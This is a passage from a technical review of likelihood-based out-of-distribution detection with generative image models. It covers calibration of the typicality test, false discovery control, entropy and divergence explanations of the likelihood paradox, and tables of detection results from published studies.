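This guarantee requires the inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. When the new input is in-distribution and exchangeable with the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ scores, so the chance that it is among the highest 1% is at most 1%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes this calculation as a permutation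 test of whether the new point is an outlier relative to the others.

The false alarm rate is correct even if the model is poor, though a poor model may detect nothing. It is also correct for any score, provided the choice of score didn't depend on the held-out data. Training inputs can't be used for calibration, because the model has adapted to them and their scores are not exchangeable with those of new inputs. For an exact guarantee, the average $\bar{L}$ should come from the training data or from a separate part of the held-out data, but with thousands of held-out inputs, the error from reusing them is tiny.

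With $n$ held-out scores, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$. For $n = 50$ this is about 0.02, so no input or batch can reach 0.01. The bootstrap threshold with $K = 50$ has a similar limitation, since 50 values contain very little information about the most extreme 1%.

An operator usually has only one held-out set, and it may be unrepresentative. Bates and colleagues show that with 100 held-out points, there is a non-negligible chance that the true rate is above 15% when the nominal rate is 10%. Even with 1,600 points, the true rate may well exceed 1.5% when the nominal rate is 1%. They propose adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of held-out sets, such as 90%, but this reduces detection power somewhat. With 1,000 held-out points, their adjustment raises a p-value of about 0.025 to about 0.038.

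### Screening many inputs

Suppose an operator screens 10,000 images, of which 100 are OOD, at a false alarm rate of 1%. The test will wrongly flag about 99 in-distribution images, so even if it catches every OOD image, about half of the alarms will be false. When a person has to review each alarm, it is more useful to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of in-distribution inputs among those flagged.

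The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls this rate. The operator sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$, and chooses a target rate $q$. The procedure then finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{kq}{m}$$

and flags the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values. If it flags 100 of the 10,000 images at a target of 10%, their p-values must all be 0.001 or less, which is far stricter than the 1% rule.

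The p-values are not independent, because they all rely on the same held-out set. If that set contains unusually low scores, every new input looks more suspicious. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still keeps the false discovery rate at or below the target, on average over held-out sets. Fisher's method, which pools the p-values of many inputs to test whether any of them are outliers, can raise too many false alarms because of this dependence. With three times as many new inputs as held-out ones, its false alarm rate rises from a nominal 5% to 20.5%.

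The held-out set also has to be larger when you test more inputs. With 5,000 held-out images, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0002. In the example, $kq/m$ reaches that value only when $k$ is at least 20, so the procedure flags either 20 or more images or none. With 500 held-out images, it flags either 200 or more or none, and since only 100 of the test images are OOD, it would almost certainly flag none.

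Bergamin and colleagues tried the procedure on p-values that combined the typicality statistic with one based on the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters. It worked well for a model trained on FashionMNIST. For one trained on CIFAR-10, with targets below 20%, it flagged only five images, all in-distribution. A detector can have a fairly high AUROC, because it ranks most OOD images above most ordinary ones, and still give few of them the extreme p-values that this procedure needs to pick a few strange inputs out of a large collection.

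### Signs of a badly set test

An operator can find many setup mistakes using only in-distribution data. The most useful precaution is to keep a third set of in-distribution inputs that is used for neither training nor calibration.

- The false alarm rate on this third set is far from the nominal one. If the calibration is sound, the p-values of in-distribution inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, as Bergamin and colleagues found for a PixelCNN++ model trained on FashionMNIST. A pile-up near zero means too many false alarms.
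- The threshold moves noticeably when the operator repeats the bootstrap with a different random seed. $K$ is then too small.
- The held-out average is far from $\bar{L}$ compared with the spread of batch averages. The model may have overfitted, or someone may have prepared the two sets of data differently.
- Nearly all false alarms fall on one side of the average. Either the distribution is skewed or the reference average is in the wrong place.
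- The alarm rate jumps when the batch size changes. In the Gaussian example, applying the threshold for ten images to single images would flag about 42% of ordinary ones. Applying the single-image threshold to batches of ten would hide all but enormous shifts.
- A VAE gives the same input a different score each time. Its likelihood estimate depends on randomly drawn codes, so Morningstar and colleagues tie the random seed to the input.
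- Alarms cluster by patient, camera or day. Inputs from one source resemble each other, which breaks exchangeability if the held-out set contains other sources. Bomatter and Gouk cut their recordings into two-second segments and keep all segments from one participant in the same split. Otherwise the held-out segments would come from people the model already knew, and the threshold could be too tight for new patients.

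Differences in how data are recorded or processed can also distort the test's results. Bomatter and Gouk list mismatched sampling rates, filter settings and electrode orders as mistakes that could plausibly occur with brain recordings. Bergamin and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 Glow model on CelebA faces and changed only the interpolation method used to shrink the images. The AUROC of the typicality statistic was 0.39 with bilinear interpolation, which smooths the image, and 0.89 with nearest-neighbour interpolation, which keeps it sharp, so the test was responding largely to the resizing.

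Each new version of the model needs a new average and threshold, even if its overall likelihood has hardly changed. Bergamin and colleagues trained two Glow models on FashionMNIST with different optimisers. The models scored 3.04 and 3.02 bits per dimension on held-out images, but their typicality AUROCs against MNIST were 0.48 and 0.70. Recalibration restores the false alarm rate, but finding out whether the detection rate has fallen requires a new test on OOD examples.

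## Which inputs the test can detect

Given a large enough batch, the typicality test detects a source of unfamiliar inputs if and only if their average negative log-likelihood differs from that of familiar inputs. This average increases with both the source's distance from the model and its entropy, so lower entropy can offset a greater distance.

### What the statistic converges to

Suppose every input in a batch comes from a distribution $q$, and let $p$ be the model's distribution. As the batch size $M$ grows, the law of large numbers takes the batch's average negative log-likelihood to the cross-entropy of $q$ under $p$:

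$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[-\log p(x)] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

If the operator compares this average with the model's entropy, the typicality statistic therefore converges to

$$\hat{\epsilon} \to \big|\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + H(q) - H(p)\,\big|.$$

The divergence is zero if $q = p$ and positive otherwise, while the difference in entropy can have either sign. The formula assumes the divergence is finite. It would be infinite if the model gave zero density to some inputs that $q$ produces, but a flow with Gaussian codes gives every image a positive density.

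The usual version of the test uses the training average instead. If $p^*$ is the distribution that produced the training data, the limit becomes

$$\hat{\epsilon} \to \big|\,H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - H(p^*) - \mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)\,\big|.$$

The model's entropy no longer appears in this limit. If the model is imperfect, the limit can be above zero even when $q = p$, so the test may flag a large batch of the model's own samples.

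### When unfamiliar inputs get higher likelihoods

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, used this decomposition to explain why the likelihood threshold fails. With a perfect model, inputs from $q$ have the higher average likelihood when

$$H(p) - H(q) > \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

that is, when their entropy is lower than the model's by more than the divergence. This also accounts for the asymmetry between paired datasets. When the unfamiliar data have the higher entropy, both terms lower their likelihood, and the threshold works.

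Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the two terms for photographs, because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions, but the Glow results described earlier put bounds on both. No model's average negative log-likelihood can be lower than the entropy of the data, so the SVHN model's score of 2.057 bits per dimension is an upper limit on the entropy of SVHN. The CIFAR-10 model scores 2.389 on the same images, so its divergence from SVHN is at least 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 1,000 bits per image. SVHN images are far from the CIFAR-10 model by this measure, but they still get higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images because their entropy is so low.

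A difference in average log-likelihood need not affect most individual inputs, but Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show when it does. Let $\mu$ be the amount by which the average log-likelihood of the OOD inputs exceeds that of the in-distribution ones, and $\sigma^2$ the sum of the two variances. Chebyshev's inequality then implies that a random OOD input has a higher likelihood than a random in-distribution one with probability at least $1 - \sigma^2/\mu^2$. In the invented example with a mean of 6,000 nats and a standard deviation of 500, suppose OOD inputs average 4,500 nats with the same standard deviation. The probability is then at least 78%, and it is 98% if the log-likelihoods are Gaussian.

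Adding noise to images raises their entropy, so it can be used to test this explanation. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, then added Gaussian noise of increasing strength to SVHN images. The likelihood threshold performed very badly when there was little noise. Its AUROC was close to 1 once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

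Entropy does not explain every result. In another experiment, Kim and Yoon used increasingly strong pure noise as the OOD input. The CelebA model began to detect the noise at about the same strength as the SVHN model, and at a lower strength than the CIFAR-10 model, although they consider the entropies of CelebA and CIFAR-10 comparable. They suggest that the divergence term accounts for the difference.

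The reversal is also much less common outside images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested flows on 47 tabular datasets and rarely found it. They count a reversal only when most other detectors do clearly better on the same data, so a low AUROC does not count if every method does poorly on that dataset. They attribute the rarity to tables having fewer dimensions than images, usually under 100, and weaker correlations between features.

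### Where the two terms cancel

The typicality test can detect out-of-distribution inputs that receive higher likelihoods than the training data, because it flags unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones. It fails when the divergence and the difference in entropy cancel out. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that the test accounts for the entropy of the training data but not of the incoming data, so the two sources can have similar likelihoods even when their entropies and divergences are very different.

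This is easy to construct with Gaussians. Let the model be a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, and let $q$ be a Gaussian in which every coordinate has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The limit of the statistic is then

$$\frac{3072}{2}\,\big|\,s^2 + m^2 - 1\,\big| \text{ nats},$$

which is zero whenever $s^2 + m^2 = 1$. With $m = 0.6$ and $s = 0.8$, the divergence is about 685 nats and the entropy of $q$ is lower than the model's by exactly the same amount.

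These two distributions are very different. The average of an input's 3,072 coordinates is close to 0 under the model and close to 0.6 under $q$, a gap of about 33 standard deviations. A detector that checked this average would almost never make a mistake. But the typicality test with a 1% false alarm rate flags only about 0.6% of inputs from $q$, fewer than it flags from the model, because the likelihoods of inputs from $q$ are slightly less spread out. Testing inputs in larger batches doesn't improve detection.

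With a perfect model, the terms can cancel only if $q$ has lower entropy than the model, because the divergence is positive whenever $q$ differs from the model. Kim and Yoon's experiment suggests how this might happen with images. As noise is added, SVHN's average likelihood falls from above CIFAR-10's to below it, so the two averages must be equal at some noise level. At that level, the typicality test would be worse at detecting noisy SVHN images than clean ones.

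In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues found two such cases among ordinary datasets. The likelihoods of NotMNIST letters almost exactly matched those of FashionMNIST under a PixelCNN, and the likelihoods of both CIFAR datasets peaked at nearly the same value as those of CelebA under a Glow model trained on CelebA. The likelihoods overlapped less under other models, so whether the terms cancel depends on the model as well as the data.

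Using the training average widens this blind spot from a single value to a range. As the batch size grows, the bootstrap threshold approaches the gap between the training and held-out averages, which is 0.078 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 Glow model. The test then accepts any source with an average between 3.308 and 3.464, however large the batch is. In the CelebA case, Nalisnick and colleagues found that the statistic was even smaller for the OOD images than for held-out faces, so any threshold that flagged the OOD images would also have flagged the faces. An operator can narrow the range by comparing batches with a held-out average instead.

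### The consistency proposition

A test is consistent against an alternative $q$ if its detection rate approaches 100% as the batch grows. Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) state that their test's statistic stays above zero in the limit unless the typical set of $q$ is a subset of the model's typical set.

The proof is by contradiction. It starts from the assumption that the statistic converges to zero, which means that the cross-entropy of $q$ under the model equals the model's entropy. The next step, that the typical set of $q$ must therefore lie inside that of the model, is invalid. A limit of zero implies only that a random batch from $q$ falls in the model's typical set with probability approaching 1. The typical set of $q$ also contains batches that $q$ almost never produces, and these can lie outside the model's typical set.

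The Gaussian example is a counterexample even in one dimension. If the model is the standard Gaussian and $q$ has mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.8, the statistic converges to zero. A batch in which every value is 1.4 is exactly typical of $q$, because each value is one standard deviation from the mean of $q$. Under the model, the batch's average negative log-likelihood is 0.48 nats above the entropy, so the batch is outside the model's typical set for any margin below 0.48 nats. The typical set of $q$ is therefore not a subset of the model's, yet the test cannot detect $q$.

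The proposition thus understates how much the test can miss. The statistic converges to zero exactly when the cross-entropy of $q$ equals the reference value. This happens if the typical set of $q$ lies inside the model's for every margin, but it can also happen without that containment.

Nalisnick and colleagues use the subset condition to explain why their test struggles to tell CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, saying that CIFAR-10 is a subset of CIFAR-100. But the two datasets have no classes in common. Even if CIFAR-10 were a subset, the condition would not apply, because it requires the unfamiliar data's typical set to be inside the model's, not the reverse. A simpler explanation, from the limit formula, is that the two datasets have nearly the same average likelihood.

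### The effect of batch size

When the averages differ, the batch size determines how often the test notices. Suppose that the OOD log-likelihoods are shifted by $\delta$ standard deviations but have the same spread as the in-distribution ones, and that batch averages are Gaussian. Because averaging divides the spread by $\sqrt{M}$, the shift is equivalent to $\delta\sqrt{M}$ standard deviations of the average. For a false alarm rate of 1%, the detection rate is

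$$\Phi(\delta\sqrt{M} - 2.576) + \Phi(-\delta\sqrt{M} - 2.576),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$.

| Shift, in standard deviations | $M=1$ | $M=2$ | $M=10$ | $M=25$ | $M=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1% | 1% | 4% | 9% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 3% | 16% | 47% | 99% |
| 1 | 6% | 12% | 72% | 99% | over 99% |
| 2 | 28% | 60% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

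The test rarely detects a shift of one standard deviation from a single input, but it reliably detects one from a batch of 25. Halving the shift quadruples the number of inputs needed for the same detection rate. To detect 90% of shifted batches, the test needs about 15 inputs per batch if the shift is one standard deviation and about 60 if it is half that. Reaching the same rate with single inputs requires a shift of almost four standard deviations.

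Larger batches don't help if OOD log-likelihoods have the same average as in-distribution ones and differ only in spread. If their standard deviation is twice as large, their batch averages also have twice the usual standard deviation at every batch size, so the detection rate stays at about 20%. If it is half as large, the test detects essentially nothing. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would detect either difference in a large enough batch.

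### Batches from more than one source

The test can miss an OOD input when the rest of the batch is ordinary, as the earlier example of ten images showed. If only a fraction $f$ of the inputs are OOD, the average moves by $f\delta$ instead of $\delta$. To detect a given source as reliably as before, the batch has to be about $1/f^2$ times as large, or 100 times as large when one input in ten is OOD.

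In principle, the typicality test can still detect the mixture if the batch is large enough and the mixture's average likelihood differs from that of in-distribution data. *USAD* (2026) proposes a batch test for images that an attacker has altered, and proves that its detection rate approaches 100% as the batch grows if a non-negligible fraction of the batch is adversarial. That test uses different statistics and covers only alterations that affect them.

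Different kinds of out-of-distribution input in the same batch can also cancel each other out. The CIFAR-10 Glow model described earlier assigns 0.589 bits per dimension to a uniform grey image and 15.773 to random noise. A batch of 31 grey images and seven noise images averages 3.386, exactly the training average, so the typicality statistic is zero even though the batch contains no photographs. Testing the images one by one would almost certainly detect all of them.

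An alarm also doesn't identify the inputs that caused it. The operator has to discard the whole batch or examine each input separately.

### Alternatives that no single statistic can detect

Testing inputs individually avoids these problems, but Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that any statistic computed from a single input will fail to detect some out-of-distribution inputs, even if the detector knows the true distribution of the data.

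Let $\phi(x)$ be any statistic that turns an input into a number, such as its log-likelihood. Suppose that, for a set of values with positive probability, several inputs share the same value of $\phi$. Then there is a distribution $q$, different from $p$, for which every test based on $\phi$ has a detection rate equal to its false alarm rate, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues prove this by constructing $q$. For each shared value, they make some of the inputs that have it less probable and the others more probable, so that the total probability of each value stays the same. The statistic therefore has the same distribution under $q$ as under $p$, and any rule based on its value flags inputs from both at the same rate.

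For the biased coin described earlier, the likelihood of 100 tosses depends only on the number of heads. Suppose a source draws the number of heads from the correct distribution but always puts the heads first. Anyone looking at the sequences would notice the pattern immediately, but their likelihoods would have exactly the correct distribution.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the result with a standard Gaussian in two dimensions, whose density depends only on the distance from the origin. They construct two alternatives that keep this distance:

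- The first draws a point $(x_1, x_2)$ from the Gaussian and flips the sign of $x_2$ whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs. All the points end up in two opposite quadrants, and the other half of the plane is empty.
- The second moves each point to $(z, z)$, where $z^2 = (x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2$. All the points end up on a diagonal line.

The log-likelihood under the original Gaussian has the same distribution in all three cases. The first alternative doubles the density on half of the plane, which makes the divergence $\log 2$ and lowers the entropy by $\log 2$, so the two cancel.

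Testing batches doesn't help here if the detector uses only likelihoods, because any summary of the likelihoods, including their average, has the same distribution under the alternatives as under the original Gaussian. A batch test that uses the points themselves could succeed. In the first alternative, for instance, the two coordinates have a correlation of about 0.64, compared with zero in the original Gaussian.

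*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to show that different alternatives can have the same distribution of a statistic, so a single score can't distinguish between them either. The paper recommends measuring several statistics at once. This reduces the number of alternatives that a detector misses but doesn't eliminate them, since Zhang and colleagues' construction also works for several statistics if different inputs can have the same values for all of them.

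Detection may still work in practice despite this result, because the alternatives that defeat a given statistic may never occur. Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers need to specify which OOD distributions matter before they compare detectors. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove that a detector can't always learn the task even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. It can learn the task if a fixed minimum distance separates the two kinds of input, or if they don't overlap and one of the two densities is sufficiently smooth. Even then, it may be impossible to put a limit in advance on how much training data the detector needs, unless the familiar inputs all lie within a bounded region.

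### Typicality when the likelihood is at chance

Zhang and colleagues also claim that the typicality statistic is no better than chance whenever the log-likelihood is no better than chance. They reason that the reference average is a constant, so subtracting it only shifts and scales the distribution of log-likelihoods. The claim is true of their Gaussian examples, where the distributions match exactly, but false in general. The typicality statistic also takes an absolute value, which folds the distribution at the reference average and can turn a difference in spread into a difference in typicality.

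Suppose the in-distribution and OOD log-likelihoods are both Gaussian with the same mean, and the OOD standard deviation is $r$ times the in-distribution one. Ranking inputs by likelihood gives an AUROC of 0.5 for any $r$. The typicality statistic has an AUROC of

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan r,$$

which is 0.70 for $r = 2$ and 0.30 for $r = 1/2$. Typicality can therefore succeed where the likelihood is useless, but it can also do worse than guessing, because OOD inputs with a narrow spread look more typical than the real data. Kim and Yoon measured something similar for CelebA faces under a flow trained on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.63 for the likelihood threshold and 0.36 for typicality.

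### Deliberate evasion

To get a particular input past the test, an attacker only has to bring one number, the test statistic, into the accepted range.

With a Gaussian model, the opponent can easily make any pattern exactly typical by treating it as a deviation from the mean and adjusting its contrast until its distance from the mean is $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. With a neural network, the opponent would need access to the model's likelihoods, or to a similar model, to check the effect of each change. If an image's likelihood is too high, a little noise may be enough to lower it, as it was for SVHN. Blurring an image or reducing its contrast would usually raise its likelihood. When the operator tests batches, an opponent who controls several inputs doesn't have to alter the important one, because another input can bring the average back to normal.

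## Results on image datasets

On most pairs of image datasets, the typicality test detects nearly every OOD batch of ten or more images, but on a few it fails at any practical batch size. With single images, its results range from almost perfect to worse than guessing, depending on both the model and the data.

### The 2019 experiments

Nalisnick and colleagues tried the test in 2019 on the dataset pairs on which the likelihood threshold had failed a year earlier. They trained Glow, PixelCNN and a VAE on FashionMNIST, and Glow alone on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their main results are for batches of 2, 10 and 25 images at a nominal false alarm rate of 1%, averaged over ten repeats. The table gives the share of OOD batches that the test flagged.

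| Model | Trained on | OOD images | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN | FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| VAE | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 37% | 94% | 96% |
| VAE | FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 99% | 100% | 100% |
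| Glow | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | SVHN | ImageNet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

With ten images per batch, the test separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN perfectly, whichever dataset the model was trained on, whereas a likelihood threshold works in only one of the two cases. With two images per batch, the test detected 98% of CIFAR-10 pairs when the model was trained on SVHN, but only 42% of SVHN pairs when it was trained on CIFAR-10, because the entropy and divergence terms partly cancel in that case.

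The figures for pairs are the least certain. Over the ten repeats, the standard deviation is 9 percentage points for the 42% and 13 for PixelCNN's 56% on MNIST. A t-test, which doesn't use the bootstrap, varied by at most one point on the same likelihoods, so most of the variation probably comes from setting the threshold with only 50 simulated batches. An operator who calibrates once could therefore get a noticeably better or worse detector than average.

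CIFAR-10 images are hard to detect with the ImageNet model because their average likelihood is close to that of ImageNet images. Under the Gaussian formula given earlier, a shift of 0.6 standard deviations would give detection rates of 4%, 25% and 66%, not far from the measured 2%, 20% and 74%. The VAE's results on MNIST don't fit that formula. A detection rate of 94% for batches of ten should rise to almost 100% for batches of 25, but it reached only 96%. A few images with extreme likelihoods could explain this, since they would affect both the threshold and the batch averages.

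### Pairs that the test could not separate

The test failed most clearly with PixelCNN on NotMNIST. It flagged 1% of the batches of letters at every batch size, less than the 3% to 5% of ordinary FashionMNIST batches that it flagged by mistake. The letters' likelihoods almost exactly matched those of the clothing, so larger batches could not help. With the VAE's likelihoods, the same test caught 99% of pairs of letters, so NotMNIST is not inherently hard to tell from FashionMNIST.

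For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 was almost as difficult to detect. Even with 150 images per batch, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches. If a simple shift in the average explains this rate, the shift is about 0.14 standard deviations, and detecting 90% of batches would take roughly 740 images in each.

The third case was Glow trained on CelebA, which gave both CIFAR datasets nearly the same likelihoods as faces. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that detectors relying on the distribution of likelihoods have a fundamental limitation, seemingly worse than the reversal they had reported in 2018. The reversal leaves the two sets of likelihoods far apart, so a two-sided test can detect the difference.

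### Other tests on the same models

The 2019 experiments also compared the typicality test with five alternatives at the same nominal false alarm rate. The next table shows detection rates for batches of ten in the cases where the methods differ most. The two kernel methods, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and kernelized Stein discrepancy (KSD), have no results for colour images because they took too much computation. The annulus method, which measures how far an image's code lies from the sphere where Gaussian codes concentrate, works only with flow models.

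| Model and training data | OOD images | Typicality | t-test | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | MMD | KSD | Annulus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 21% | 0% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 69% | 67% | 61% | 37% | 1% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 100% | 100% | 100% | 27% | 29% | – |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 61% | – |
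| VAE, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 94% | 93% | 100% | 41% | 17% | – |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 100% | 100% | 100% | – | – | 19% |
| Glow, ImageNet | SVHN | 100% | 100% | 100% | – | – | 2% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 20% | 18% | 29% | – | – | 15% |

The most revealing comparison is with the t-test, which checks only whether the new images and the training images have the same average log-likelihood and has no connection with typical sets. For batches of 10 and 25, its detection rates were always within two percentage points of the typicality test's. The typicality test had a clear lead only for pairs of MNIST digits under PixelCNN and the VAE, where it also raised more false alarms. Its success therefore comes almost entirely from comparing averages in both directions rather than from the bootstrap.

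The t-test's false alarm rate was only 0% to 4%. Nalisnick and colleagues had expected it to reject too often, because it does not account for the gap between training and held-out likelihoods, but at these batch sizes the gap is small compared with the random variation in the averages.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected nothing with pairs of images, even where the typicality test detected every pair. This may be an artefact, because with only two new values the usual large-sample approximations to its p-value never fall below 0.011, so a test at the 1% level can't reject anything. With 25 images, it was the best method for telling CIFAR-10 from ImageNet, at 89% against 74% for the typicality test, because it responds to differences in the whole distribution of likelihoods.

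MMD and KSD used the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the input, so they could separate images with equal likelihoods. With batches of 25 images under PixelCNN, MMD detected 100% and KSD 99% of the NotMNIST batches that every likelihood-based test missed. On MNIST, MMD detected only 59% of batches and KSD 70%, while the likelihood-based tests detected all of them at that size.

The annulus method detected 96% of pairs of NotMNIST letters under Glow, compared with 8% for the typicality test, but it detected no MNIST batches of any size. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that the likelihood's volume term, which the annulus method ignores, contains useful information.

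Nalisnick and colleagues left one more method out of the comparison because they could not replicate its reported results. Choi and colleagues had proposed scoring an image with several separately trained models and subtracting the variance of its log-likelihoods from their mean, a version of the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC). They expected the variance to be larger for unfamiliar images, and they reported lower scores for SVHN than for CIFAR-10. With five Glow models, Nalisnick and colleagues found that the SVHN scores overlapped with those of CIFAR-10 or exceeded them. Matching the original optimiser and stopping rule made no difference.

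The method has not worked reliably in later tests either. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.33 for the same pair with five newer models. The variance was similar for house numbers and CIFAR-10 images, perhaps because the newer models give more stable likelihoods than Glow. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty* (Osada, Takahashi and colleagues, 2022) reports an AUROC of 0.78 against a varied set of small ImageNet photographs but 0.50 against CelebA.

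### Single images

The 2019 comparison with other tests used batches of at least two images. Bergamin and colleagues measured the harder single-image case with PixelCNN++, Glow and a hierarchical VAE, which has several layers of latent variables. Each cell in the table below gives the AUROC of the plain likelihood threshold, followed by the AUROC of the typicality statistic.

| Model | FashionMNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 |
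|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++, version 1 | 0.08, 0.83 | 0.16, 0.65 | 0.52, 0.55 |
| PixelCNN++, version 2 | 0.10, 0.76 | 0.16, 0.65 | 0.52, 0.55 |
| Glow, RMSProp optimiser | 0.20, 0.48 | 0.06, 0.87 | 0.52, 0.55 |
| Glow, Adam optimiser | 0.12, 0.70 | 0.06, 0.86 | 0.52, 0.55 |
| Hierarchical VAE | 0.26, 0.49 | 0.06, 0.87 | 0.53, 0.55 |

(On FashionMNIST, the first PixelCNN++ used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and the second did not. On CIFAR-10, Bergamin and colleagues trained the first themselves and downloaded the second.)

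Typicality beat the plain likelihood in every case, but on CIFAR-100 the gain was tiny and the result was still close to chance. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC rose from 0.06 to 0.87, though even that doesn't guarantee a high detection rate when false alarms have to be rare. In the 2019 experiments, the test using Glow detected only 42% of pairs of SVHN images at a nominal 1% false-alarm rate, so a single-image test at that rate would presumably miss most SVHN images.

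On this pair, the typicality test does worse than a simpler rule that flags the images with the highest likelihoods. Reversing the likelihood ranking in this way raises Glow's AUROC from 0.06 to 0.94. The reversed rule also beats typicality for every model on FashionMNIST against MNIST, with AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.92. Typicality does worse because it also gives high scores to in-distribution images with unusually low likelihoods, and some of these rank above the OOD images.

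But the reversed rule fails when the datasets swap roles. With models trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, Bergamin and colleagues obtained AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 with the plain likelihood, so the reversed rule would score 0.01 to 0.02. Typicality scored 0.96 to 0.99, only slightly worse than the plain likelihood, which is the right one-sided rule here. Typicality can also fall much further behind the right rule. With the RMSProp version of Glow trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, it scored 0.48, while the reversed rule scored 0.80. The advantage of typicality is that the operator doesn't have to know in advance which one-sided rule is right.

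### How much the model matters

A model that assigns higher likelihoods to held-out images isn't necessarily a better detector. On CIFAR-10, PixelCNN++ assigned the highest likelihoods (2.94 bits per dimension, compared with 3.62 for Glow and 3.87 for the hierarchical VAE), but it was by far the worst of the three at detecting SVHN with typicality. On FashionMNIST, however, it was the best at detecting MNIST.

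Training details can matter as much as the type of model. Changing the optimiser made a large difference to Glow's typicality AUROC on FashionMNIST but hardly affected it on CIFAR-10. Bergamin and colleagues also compared two checkpoints from each optimiser's training run on CIFAR-10, and the AUROC against SVHN changed by only about 0.01 at most.

They also trained five hierarchical VAEs on each dataset with identical settings. The typicality AUROC averaged 0.87 (standard deviation 0.003) on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.51 (standard deviation 0.02) on FashionMNIST against MNIST. Their paper gives 0.49 for the FashionMNIST model in one place and 0.83 in another, and the repeated runs support the lower figure.

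The reversal doesn't require a neural network. Bergamin and colleagues fitted a mixture of 50 Gaussians to CIFAR-10, and the plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.23 against SVHN, while typicality reached 0.68. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, the likelihood did better than typicality, with an AUROC of 0.66 compared to 0.52. They caution that such simple models describe photographs very poorly.

### Newer models

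All these results come from models that are small by current standards. The Glow models in the 2019 experiments had little more than two million parameters, and the images were at most 32 by 32 pixels. Newer studies have repeated the tests with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and with flow matching, which trains a network to turn noise into images along a continuous path. These studies use better models but still only 32-by-32 images, so they don't show how the tests perform on larger ones.

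*Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024) reports that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 still gives higher likelihoods to SVHN than to its own training data.

*Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* is the broadest replication and tests every pairing of five datasets. Four of them are described above, and the fifth is GTSRB, a set of photographs of German traffic signs. The table shows the typicality AUROC with Glow, first for single images and then for batches of five.

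| Trained on | SVHN | CelebA | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | – | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.93, 1.00 | 0.98, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| CelebA | 0.87, 0.99 | – | 0.82, 0.90 | 0.77, 0.91 | 0.93, 1.00 |
| GTSRB | 0.35, 0.61 | 0.65, 0.98 | – | 0.64, 0.96 | 0.81, 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.86, 1.00 | 0.37, 0.47 | 0.67, 0.66 | – | 0.72, 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 0.89, 1.00 | 0.29, 0.43 | 0.55, 0.61 | 0.41, 0.49 | – |

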